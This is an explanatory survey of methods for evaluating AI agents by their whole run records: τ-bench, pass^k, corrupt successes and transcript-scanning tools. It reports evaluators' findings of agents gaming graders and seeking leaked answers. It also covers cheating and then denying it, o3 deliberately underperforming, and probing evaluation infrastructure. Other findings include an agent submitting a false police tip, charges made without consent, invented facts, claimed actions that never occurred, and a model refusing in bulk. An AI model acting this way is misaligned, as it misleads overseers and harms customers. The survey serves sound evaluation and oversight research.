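# Trajectory-level evaluation of AI agents: judging whole runs and testing with altered tool responses

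## What an agent's trajectory is and how reward training shapes it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, then repeatedly sends requests to outside software (tool calls) and reads what the software returns (tool responses) until it stops. Companies use such agents to repair software, search the web and serve customers. A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, from the first instructions to the final result. Some papers call it a log, trace or transcript. Trajectory-level evaluation assesses an agent by that whole record, while most tests check only the final result, such as whether the program now works, the answer matches the expected one or the booking exists.

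*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task, the rules, the available tools and the settings of the scaffold, which is the prompts and control code that turn a model into an agent. Execution is a loop. At each step the model writes text, often including reasoning, and usually a tool call. The tool's response, or an error message, is added to what the model reads at the next step. The loop ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost, which can take anywhere from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. The outputs are the final submission and its grading.

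### An airline agent, step by step

Take an invented airline whose service agent can look up bookings, fetch the company's written policy, search for flights and change reservations. One run might go like this:

1. Message from the customer: please move booking K7M2QD from the morning flight to an afternoon flight on the same day.
2. Read: the agent looks up the booking. The response gives one passenger, an economy ticket, flight 118 at 08:10.
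3. Read: the agent fetches the policy on changes. Basic economy tickets cannot change. Other tickets can, if the customer pays the fare difference, and the agent must state the cost and get a clear yes first.
4. Read: the agent searches for flights. Flight 164 leaves at 15:40, has free seats and costs $45 more.
5. Message to the customer: flight 164 is available for an extra $45; shall I change the booking?
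6. Message from the customer: yes.
7. Write: the agent moves the booking to flight 164 and charges $45. The response confirms the change.
8. Message to the customer: you are now on flight 164 at 15:40, and the change cost $45.

A read returns information without changing the airline's database. A write changes the database, and this run has only one, at step 7. The two messages to the customer don't change the database, although one obtains consent and the other is all the customer will know about what happened. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly distinguishes an agent's statement that it has booked a flight from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

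Suppose that in another run the agent doesn't check the policy or ask the customer first. It looks up the booking, finds flight 164, makes the change and tells the customer about the $45 afterwards. The final database is identical to the one from the earlier run.

### Training on the ending

Many developers train agents by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, a score that depends only on how the run ended. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training program gives the model the same task several times. The runs differ because the model's output is partly random. The program scores each run at its end, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then calculates each run's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average score from the run's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. The program adjusts the model to make text from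 runs with a positive advantage more likely and text from runs with a negative advantage less likely, then repeats the process with other tasks.

The adjustment covers the whole run. In *Self-Credit*'s formulation (2026), every token (word or piece of a word) the model wrote gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the reasoning, a tool call or the final answer. The groups of runs are small. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) sampled four runs per task to train airline service agents. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen or through tools, used eight.

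If two of four runs of the flight change succeed (scoring 1) and two fail (scoring 0), the average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.58 (dividing by one less than the number of runs). Each success then gets 0.5 / 0.58, or about +0.87, and each failure gets about −0.87.

| Run | What the agent did | Final booking | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All eight steps above | Flight 164, $45 charged | 1 | +0.87 |
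| B | Skipped the policy and the customer's consent | Flight 164, $45 charged | 1 | +0.87 |
| C | Did everything right up to the write, then entered the wrong flight | Wrong flight | 0 | −0.87 |
| D | Looked up the booking, then wrongly refused the change | Flight 118, unchanged | 0 | −0.87 |

Training reinforces run B's unauthorised charge exactly as much as run A's careful sequence, because the reward depends only on the final database, which is the same in both runs. In run C, training discourages three correct look-ups along with the one wrong entry.

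Averaging over thousands of groups partly corrects this. Correct look-ups appear in more successful runs than failed ones, so the model eventually learns to make them, even though training on run C discouraged them. Averaging helps much less with the fault in run B. When the policy permits the change, an agent that never reads the policy reaches the same outcome as one that does, so not reading it lowers the agent's reward only on tasks where the policy forbids the change. Training does even less to teach the agent to ask for consent if the customer would always have said yes, because skipping the question never changes the outcome.

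The model also learns nothing from a task when every run in the group gets the same score, because every advantage is then zero. *Screenshots or Tools?* therefore trained on 74 tasks that the agent completed between 10% and 90% of the time. If all four runs in a group were like run B, all four would count as successes, and training would not change the habit.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a run produced its result. *TRCA* (2026) states that a success-or-failure score at the end cannot reliably separate the contributions of individual actions. The problem gets harder as runs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts a model solving a mathematics problem, which writes between about 500 and 30,000 tokens in one go, with agents whose runs span 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.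 If one wrong tool call at turn 3 makes such a run fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the mistake.

Having more tools also gives an agent more ways to reach the same final state. With 13 tools, there are 2,197 possible sequences of three calls and about 138 billion of ten, before counting the different arguments each call can take. Nearly all of these sequences are useless. But calls that only read data don't change the database, so an agent can add, drop or reorder many of them and still reach the same final state, whether by reasoning or by luck.

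Reward training changes the path an agent takes, whatever the reward is attached to. Modecrua and colleagues compare an agent's runs before and after training on a task in which a customer flatters the agent while asking it to cancel two bookings and modify a third. The untrained model took 56 turns and about 27 minutes, and got neither of the two required actions right. The trained model took 28 turns and under ten minutes, and got both right. This is a single task, and the study also tried rewards for individual turns (a line of research with mixed results), so we can't tell how much an outcome reward alone would shorten the run. Still, the example shows how different two versions of one agent can look to someone reading their runs, when the score records only a 0 and a 1.

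### τ-bench

Several studies of agent trajectories use *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a test from Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. It simulates two businesses, an airline and a shop. The airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The airline also has a policy document, 50 tasks and 13 tools, six of which can change the database. The shop has 115 tasks. The agent has the policy in its instructions from the start and can reach the database only through the tools.

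A second language model plays the customer. Its instructions, which the agent never sees, give the customer's identity, wishes and sometimes mood. It can read the conversation but not the agent's tool calls or their results. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program checks whether the final database is identical to the one correct database for that task, and whether the agent's messages contain whatever information the customer needed. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

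In one shop task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more, and wants to hear both amounts. The only write that earns the reward is returning the bottle, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent may make any reads.

This removes the need for a human grader, but each task must be written carefully so that it has exactly one right ending. Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory and rewrote the instruction, repeating the process until they found no ambiguity. Even so, *Benchmark*, a page of a Princeton University leaderboard, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and contradictions in the policy. It therefore helps to know which version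 of the tasks an older airline score came from.

The software enforces some of the airline's rules, for instance by returning an error when a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. The agent has to apply others itself, such as the baggage allowance, which varies with membership and cabin. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient. Their example, a retail version of run B, is an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

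*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) extended the test with a telecom business in which the simulated user also has tools, so the agent must guide the user's actions as well as take its own. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in 2026, corrected tasks in all three businesses and added voice tests and a banking business with 698 internal documents to search. The earlier tasks no longer separate strong models well. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on τ²-bench, but between 0.28 and 0.61 on harder tasks they generated for the same businesses. They still checked the final state, though they noted that this check overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

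### Repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

An agent that succeeds once may fail the next time on the same task, so evaluators run each task repeatedly. Two measures summarise the results, and their names are unhelpfully alike. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all k succeed. If the chance of success in a single run is p, then

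pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.8, then for five runs pass@5 is 1 − 0.2^5, about 99.97%, and pass^5 is 0.8^5, about 33%. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can try five patches and keep the one that works, but an airline needs pass^5 because its customers get one run each and expect it to go right.

In practice p is unknown, so pass^k and pass@k have to be estimated from repeated runs. If c of n runs of a task succeed, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The unbiased estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Six successes in eight runs give an estimated pass^3 of 20/56, or 36%. Cubing the observed success rate of 75% would give 42%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

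The evaluator computes these figures for each task before averaging them, because agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed. Suppose one agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest. Both average 80%, but the chance of succeeding in all five of five runs (pass^5) is 33% for the first and 80% for the second. Real agents fall in between. In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on about 61% of shop tasks in a single run and on just under 25% in all eight of eight runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 2%. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to average success rates partly because they hide this difference. They point out that an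 airline can plan around an agent that always fails at the same tasks, but hardly around one that fails at random.

Pass^k still only measures how runs end. An agent that always behaved as in run B would have a perfect pass^k on this flight change for any k. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure separately how similar the paths are, for example by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into another and dividing by the length of the longer one. Run A makes four tool calls and run B makes the same calls except the one for the policy, so the distance between them is 1/4, or 0.25. This distance shows that the paths differ but doesn't show which of them was acceptable.

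### Scoring the ending and scoring the work

An outcome score depends only on the final answer or final state. A process score rates how well the agent carried out the task, whether or not it reached the goal. Run B earns a full outcome score but a poor process score. Run C earns no outcome score because of its single wrong entry, though its process score is fairly good. Simple programs can check parts of the process, such as whether a policy look-up came before the write. For parts that require reading the trajectory, evaluators increasingly use a trajectory judge, a model or system of models that reads and scores it.

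Evaluating whole runs involves reading them, judging them and altering tool responses. Reading runs requires recording them in enough detail and knowing what to look for. The judging can be done by a program, a person or a trajectory judge whose verdicts people have checked. Evaluators also have to alter tool responses, because a record of a run doesn't show what the agent would have done if the tools had returned something different. In run A, the agent fetched the policy and then changed the flight, but an agent that ignored the policy would have done the same. If the evaluator alters the response at step 3 so that the policy forbids changes to economy tickets, and the agent still changes the flight, then the look-up had no effect on the decision.

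## What final scores miss

A company that chooses an agent by its test score assumes that the score reflects what the agent can do, that an agent that can do the test's tasks will be useful in the company's own work, and that it will do that work without causing harm. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of trajectories from public tests, compared their findings with those of other evaluators, and collected cases in which each assumption was wrong. These cases did not show up in the scores, so evaluators found them by reading trajectories.

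### Scores that are too high

An agent can earn a point without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the results of a search through trajectories from its earlier tests. A language model looked for runs in which the agent had solved a task in an unintended way, and people checked every successful case it reported. Some agents had found information they wouldn't have in real work, such as a published solution to the puzzle, which CAISI calls solution contamination. Others had passed the automatic grader without doing the task, which it calls grader gaming.

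| Test | Unintended solution | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 security puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 software repairs) | Read a later version of the code, which already contained the repair | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code that passed the tests but would not fix the fault | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks on known security flaws) | Produced the effect the grader looks for without using the flaw | Several models, often on the same tasks |

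Five undeserved passes add one percentage point to o4-mini's score on a test with 498 tasks. If a test has only 15 tasks, an agent that finds a loophole in one of them every time gains almost seven points.

All 14 models that CAISI checked for guessing tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, some in most of their runs, but none guessed right. An outcome score counts these runs as ordinary failures. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. The models also had different numbers of runs on some tests, so the counts are a poor basis for ranking them.

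The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) directly studied attempts to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. These tests ask an agent to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system, within a defined scope and a set of rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside that scope or breaks the rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not it intends to deceive. None of the prompts encouraged cheating. A language model read each trajectory, including the agent's reasoning, and labelled both the whole run and the individual actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used cheating cases that people had identified to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor still misses some, AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds.

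Every model in the study tried to cheat in some of its runs. The rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability, and AISI concludes that it depends heavily on how each developer trains its models. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for the answer.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They did not reliably acknowledge the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not a dependable guide either. Models often took a prohibited action without reasoning about it, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Evaluators therefore have to look at an agent's actions to know what it did.

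AISI's staff review trajectories by hand before publishing a capability result, and they know of no successful cheating in the results they have reported, so these findings don't mean that its published scores are inflated. But the review is slow, and cheating can still spoil an evaluation. AISI says, for example, that cheating significantly affected the assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

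A test can also give answers away by accident. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine tests, a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. After running an agent scaffold from τ-bench's official code, they found that the scaffold's worked examples included actual test tasks, and they had to discard the results. They also used language models to search 1,634 trajectories from three other tests, and checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, the agent had found the answer key online. On two scientific programming tests, some agents had written plausible values directly into their code to get past the checks.

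### Scores that are too low

The same review found faults that lowered scores. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or missing software. The obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure, since agents often recover from errors. Conflicting instructions clearly caused other failures. AssistantBench's instructions are to return a blank answer if the agent can't find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark a separate field as unsuccessful. Some models followed the scaffold's instructions and explained in the answer field why they were abstaining, which the grader counted as a wrong answer.

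Kirgis and colleagues list several other causes. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on HCAST, a set of software tasks. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, an overly strict margin for numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Faulty tasks roughly halved average pass^5 in τ-bench's airline test. Graders also commonly count a refusal as a failure, even though a model that declines a hacking task may be able to do it. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty.

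A score of zero can come from a lack of ability, a broken tool, a refusal, a bad answer key or a deliberate mistake. This matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a score that is too low makes the model look safer than it is.

### Ability that doesn't carry over

Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to how useful an agent will be. SWE-bench counts a software repair as successful if the code passes a set of tests, but code that passes can still be hard to read or maintain. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that pass.

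A final score can depend as much on the test conditions as on the quality of the agent's work. When a time limit cuts runs short, a slightly faster agent may score much higher than a slower one, although a customer who can wait would hardly notice the difference. In some cybersecurity tests, agents kept improving as evaluators let them process ten or a hundred times as much text, so a score from a test with a low limit underestimates what an attacker with a higher limit could do. A web agent can also get better at most of a task, but its final score may not change if it still stops at the same pop-up window.

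Trajectories contain some evidence about these questions. In the leaderboard review, agents that used tools to check their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the test. This is only a correlation. An agent close to a solution has more to check, so checking may partly be a sign of success rather than its cause. But an employer choosing between two agents with equal scores would still want to know if only one of them checks its work.

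### Harm behind a score

An outcome score can also hide harm, whether the run succeeds or fails. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web agent tests give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task. They also found agents paying for flights with the wrong card.

One run at AISI would have scored zero whatever the agent did, because a configuration error had made the task impossible. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

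A corrupt success is a run that reaches the right final state but breaks a rule or misinforms the user. Run B in the flight-change example was one because the agent charged the customer $45 without asking. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how common such runs are on τ-bench by running GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times each on every airline and shop task.

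Their method compares what the agent read, said and did, using four consistency checks:

- Policy compliance: the agent's actions follow the company's policy.
- Policy faithfulness: what the agent tells the customer about the policy is true.
- Execution consistency: the agent's statements about its own actions match its tool calls.
- Data faithfulness: the facts it gives, such as prices and dates, come from the tool responses.

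Two further checks test whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every direct question. Cao and colleagues score each check 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, then multiply all six scores by the τ-bench reward, so a single failure reduces a successful run's score to 0. Run B fails policy compliance and passes the rest, so its "gated" score is 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.

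| Business and model | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes | Pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Shop, Kimi | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Shop, Mistral | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Airline, Kimi | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Airline, Mistral | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

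The corrupt share is the fall in the success rate divided by the original rate, which for GPT-5 in the shop is (0.79 − 0.58) / 0.79, or 27%. Between 27% and 78% of the successes that τ-bench reported were corrupt, and no model completed more than 24% of the tasks cleanly in all four runs.

The gate also reverses the order of Mistral and Kimi in the shop. Mistral has the higher ordinary success rate, 0.68 to 0.61, but Kimi has the higher gated rate, 0.27 to 0.16. Their gated pass^4 scores, 0.03 for Mistral and 0.04 for Kimi, differ by only one or two of the shop's 115 tasks, too few to favor either model. GPT-5 leads on every measure.

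The models failed in different ways. Mistral's main problem was making things up. It passed the data faithfulness check in only 45% of its airline runs, and its errors included miscalculated refunds and invented flight details. It still answered customers' questions in 99% of those runs and always kept an appropriate tone, so a customer might well have been satisfied. In Kimi's corrupt airline successes, 78% of the violations involved breaking or misstating the policy. GPT-5 more often promised an action, got the customer's agreement and then never made the tool call.

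GPT-5, one of the three models under test, was the judge that produced all the labels behind the gate. It received the policy, the task's expected solution and the full trajectory. People checked a random sample of 150 of its judgements and confirmed 134, or 89%. They also read all 131 airline runs that it labelled as corrupt successes and agreed with 124 of the labels, or between 94% and 95% for each model. The seven mistakes included cases where the agent only paraphrased the policy, for instance by calling a ticket "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable". The three models had about 296 successful airline runs between them, so removing the seven lowers the corrupt share from 44% to 42%.

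The judge's false alarms therefore explain little of the result. But the airline review covered only runs the judge had flagged, so it can't show how many corrupt successes the judge missed. If GPT-5, as the judge, tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, part of its lead over the other two models is an artefact of the judging.

The test itself also had faults. In some runs, the simulated customer approved a change and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could act. Some of these runs counted as successes by accident.

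### Which violations matter

The gate in this study treats a slightly wrong statement about the policy the same as an unauthorised charge. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. Another study shows how much the weighting can matter.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check trajectories against them. The tool checked 424 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of 58 Claude runs with a perfect score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule.

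Most of these violations were of one minor kind, so the result is less like the corrupt success result than it sounds. The instructions forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and Claude repeatedly did both. This accounted for 449 of the 723 violations that Sharma and colleagues report across 128 of Claude's 140 runs. If all 128 runs contained this violation, then at least 46 of the 48 did, because only 82 of the 140 runs fell short of a perfect score. The 83% therefore mostly reflects this one kind of violation, and it doesn't show how many of the 48 runs contained anything worse.

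Some failures were more serious. Claude failed 30 times to check the database after a change, and 11 times it did arithmetic without the calculator its instructions required. In seven instances, o4-mini changed a customer's account without verifying the customer's identity, which neither of the other models did. A company choosing by overall AgentPex score would still have picked o4-mini, which scored highest of the three, 62.9 against Claude's 57.6, partly because it never combined text with a tool call.

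Sharma and colleagues ask whether some of this disobedience might be desirable. For example, an agent saves time if it correctly adds $248 and $259 without the calculator. Such cases are hard to judge partly because agents' instructions seldom distinguish mandatory rules from advice about style. AgentPex can also count the same mistake twice if it extracts overlapping rules.

To judge how serious a violation is, evaluators can ask what the rule protects and what would happen if the agent broke it in worse circumstances. Skipping an identity check does no harm if the customer is genuine, but it would give a fraudster access to the account. Combining text with a tool call is usually harmless, though it would matter if the text announced a result that the tool had not yet returned. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the organisation deploying the agent should decide which violations count, because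 it knows its customers and its legal duties. It should decide before seeing the results, and it needs a separate count for each serious rule, since good formatting can offset an identity failure in an average.

### Unintended actions on real websites

The customers and money in these simulations are imaginary, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes runs that reached real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local government agencies. The agents exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data and got past the limits of their own web-reading tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had disclosed in July and September.

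In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the agent reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through its form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the agent wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

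According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in the week of the report, more than eleven weeks after the agent sent it. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", by which it means Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The company is changing its training, and has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

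If the task is to carry out an example task on a web page, completing a form does not look like a failure. Keeping the trajectory is not enough, because someone or something has to read it and recognise that the form is real and the statement false. Even a large search can miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first scan for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out the set containing a fourth incident.

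### The objection that only results matter

Some people argue that success should count however the agent achieves it. They see a shortcut that evaluators did not foresee as a sign of ability, and they think evaluators should not dictate how an agent works. They add that anyone worried about costly or dangerous actions can test for those separately.

Kirgis and colleagues answer that this confuses testing an agent with using it. A test result is valuable because it predicts how the agent will behave later, when the scaffold, tools or customers may differ. In an invented example, one airline agent never reads the policy and makes every change that customers request. Another reads and follows the policy but enters the wrong details on a tenth of all tasks. If the policy permits 90% of the requests in the test, both agents score 90%. If the airline then tightens its policy to permit only 60%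 of requests, the first agent gets 60% right and the second still gets 90%. Evaluators could not have predicted this difference from the test scores alone, but they had reason to expect it from the first agent's trajectories, none of which included a policy look-up.

Separate safety tests are useful, but they test only for dangers someone has thought of. Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions covered purchases, accounts and personal data. Better-designed tests have the same limitation, since designers can close only the loopholes they know about.

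The objection does hold when a check on the result covers everything the user cares about and the work itself can't affect anyone else. For example, a mathematician can rely on a theorem with a computer-checked proof however the agent found the proof, as long as the formal statement is the intended one. But to judge whether the agent can prove new theorems, the mathematician also needs to know whether it copied the proof from a website.

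The objection also holds for steps that serve no purpose of their own. An agent that looks up the flights before the booking, or makes one look-up where the test's author expected two, has done nothing wrong. A process score that penalises such differences measures how closely the agent imitates the author. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks with a similar fault, where the expected solution left out a legitimate alternative and the database check marked down agents that took it.

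## Recording runs and deciding what to look for

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, collected common practice from AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere into a procedure for analysing trajectories. Kirgis and colleagues give four principles that cover much of the same ground. Together they suggest this order of work:

1. Choose the question. It may concern the test itself, the agent's usefulness or its safety.
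2. Confirm that the record contains what the question needs.
3. Read a sample of runs.
4. Turn the question into conditions that a run either meets or doesn't.
5. Label the runs by program, by model or by hand.
6. Check the labels against people's judgements, on runs that nobody used when writing the conditions.
7. Relate the labels to the outcomes.

Evaluators usually have to repeat some steps. Reading a sample often leads them to change the question, and if agreement with people is poor at step 6, they have to rewrite the conditions.

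### What to save

An evaluator can't repeat a run exactly, so anything missing from the record is usually lost for good.

| Save | Without it, nobody can tell |
|---|---|
| The full instructions, including the policy | Whether the agent broke a rule |
| Tool definitions | Whether the agent misused a tool or never had the right one |
| Every message and tool call, in order | Whether the customer agreed before the charge or after it |
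| Every tool response, in full | Whether the agent invented a price or read it |
| Errors, timeouts and limits reached | Whether the agent lacked the ability or the software broke |
| The state before and after the run | Whether the agent changed something it never mentioned |
| The grader's input, criteria and decision | Whether the grader marked a right answer wrong |

The instructions are hard to save in full because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add some. The safest record is the exact text sent to the model at each step. Error messages should also be saved exactly. In AgentHarm, a test of how readily agents carry out harmful tasks, error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark". Dubois and colleagues report that researchers noticed only later that this could reveal the test to the model.

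A complete record doesn't help if the judge receives only part of it. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces Inspect Scout, a free tool that the institute built with Meridian Labs. It runs "scanners", programs or model prompts that look for a pattern in each run. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the model-based scanner removes system messages (the agent's standing instructions) by default. Companies commonly put their policy in these messages, so an evaluator who keeps the default may be asking a model to check compliance with a policy it can't see.

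Evaluators often delete incomplete runs before they begin scoring, which keeps results comparable between models. They should count those runs first, though, because a model whose runs often crash may otherwise look as dependable as one whose runs don't.

### Reading a sample

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), UK AISI examined 6,390 runs, in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Staff began by reading some failed runs from ten of the tasks and noticed that one model, which they call B4, kept refusing. The scoring had counted these refusals as failures. Staff then counted messages and found that about 30% of B4's runs were around 800 messages long. In those runs, 95% of its messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent the refusal through the tool for submitting answers, which it called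 60,000 times in its 710 runs.

A random sample gives a picture of typical runs, but faults tend to collect in unusual ones. Dubois and colleagues suggest also reading:

- successes that took suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found a shortcut
- runs that hit a limit or a tool error
- tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails
- easy tasks that an agent failed although it solved harder ones.

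The reader should go through some runs in full. For others, the beginning and end or a few messages on either side of an error are enough.

### From a question to a rubric

"Does the agent treat customers fairly?" is a reasonable question to start with, but two people reading the same run could answer it differently. Reading runs like A and B from the invented airline would suggest something narrower: did the agent charge a customer without consent? A run meets this description if the agent makes a change that costs money and either of two things is true:

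- the agent had not told the customer the amount beforehand
- the customer had not said yes after hearing it.

Reading more runs reveals cases these conditions don't settle. A customer may say "book it, whatever it costs" before hearing a price. The agent may get a yes for one flight and book another at the same price. The charge may fail with an error, so no money moves. The evaluator has to decide how to grade each case and add the decision to the rubric with an example, because a model will otherwise grade them inconsistently.

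Dubois and colleagues describe this process for refusals in cybersecurity tests. They first searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able", but models refused in too many ways for this to work. They then used a model as a scanner to sort each run into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. The scanner chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 runs labelled by a researcher. When they reviewed the results, they noticed agents that gave up by claiming the task was impossible, so they added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal. They then ran the scanner on the same labelled runs again. This second comparison was useful for debugging, but the runs were no longer held out, because they had shaped the definition.

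The results also depend on what the judging model receives alongside the run. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models each read the run, the original score, the intended solution and a list of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each model rates its confidence in its findings from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports findings with an average rating of at least 5. The models had struggled to tell from the run alone whether the agent had succeeded, and they raised many false alarms on puzzles until CAISI gave them the intended solution.

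The evaluator must also choose how much of a run to judge at once. UK AISI got more reliable results by checking one message at a time than by submitting whole runs. This works for finding refusals, but a judge can't assess consent from a single message. AISI's scan of 90 long failed runs cost about £30 for each statement it searched for, or 33p per run.

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, suits the more exploratory stages because its users can ask questions about a whole collection of runs. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* presents a workflow in which a model reads each run separately to look for a behaviour, and a later step groups the results. Both Docent and Inspect Scout save much of the reading, but users still have to decide what counts as an example of the behaviour they are looking for.

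### How much misses and false alarms matter

Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain a deleted customer database. A scanner finds nine of them and wrongly flags 50 of the other 990. This is a good scanner for a safety team, because someone can read the 59 flagged runs, discard 50 and investigate nine real incidents. Checking the false alarms takes perhaps a day, while the tenth deletion goes unnoticed. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise concentrating on reducing misses when searching for rare, serious acts. For the same reason, CAISI starts with deliberately "overzealous" reviewers. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends, for instance, flagging every internet search and narrowing the criteria afterwards.

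The same scanner overestimates how common deletions are, flagging 5.9% of runs when 1% contain one. Checking every flag by hand lowers the estimate to 0.9%, but correcting the remaining error requires knowing how many deletions the scanner missed. An evaluator who wants to estimate the rate needs both the scanner's false positive rate and its miss rate, and so has to check some unflagged runs as well.

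Finding nothing is also hard to interpret. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, work out how many runs an evaluator must examine before an empty search means much. If a share p of runs contain the problem and the reader notices it with probability s, the chance of finding none in n independent runs is

(1 − p × s)^n

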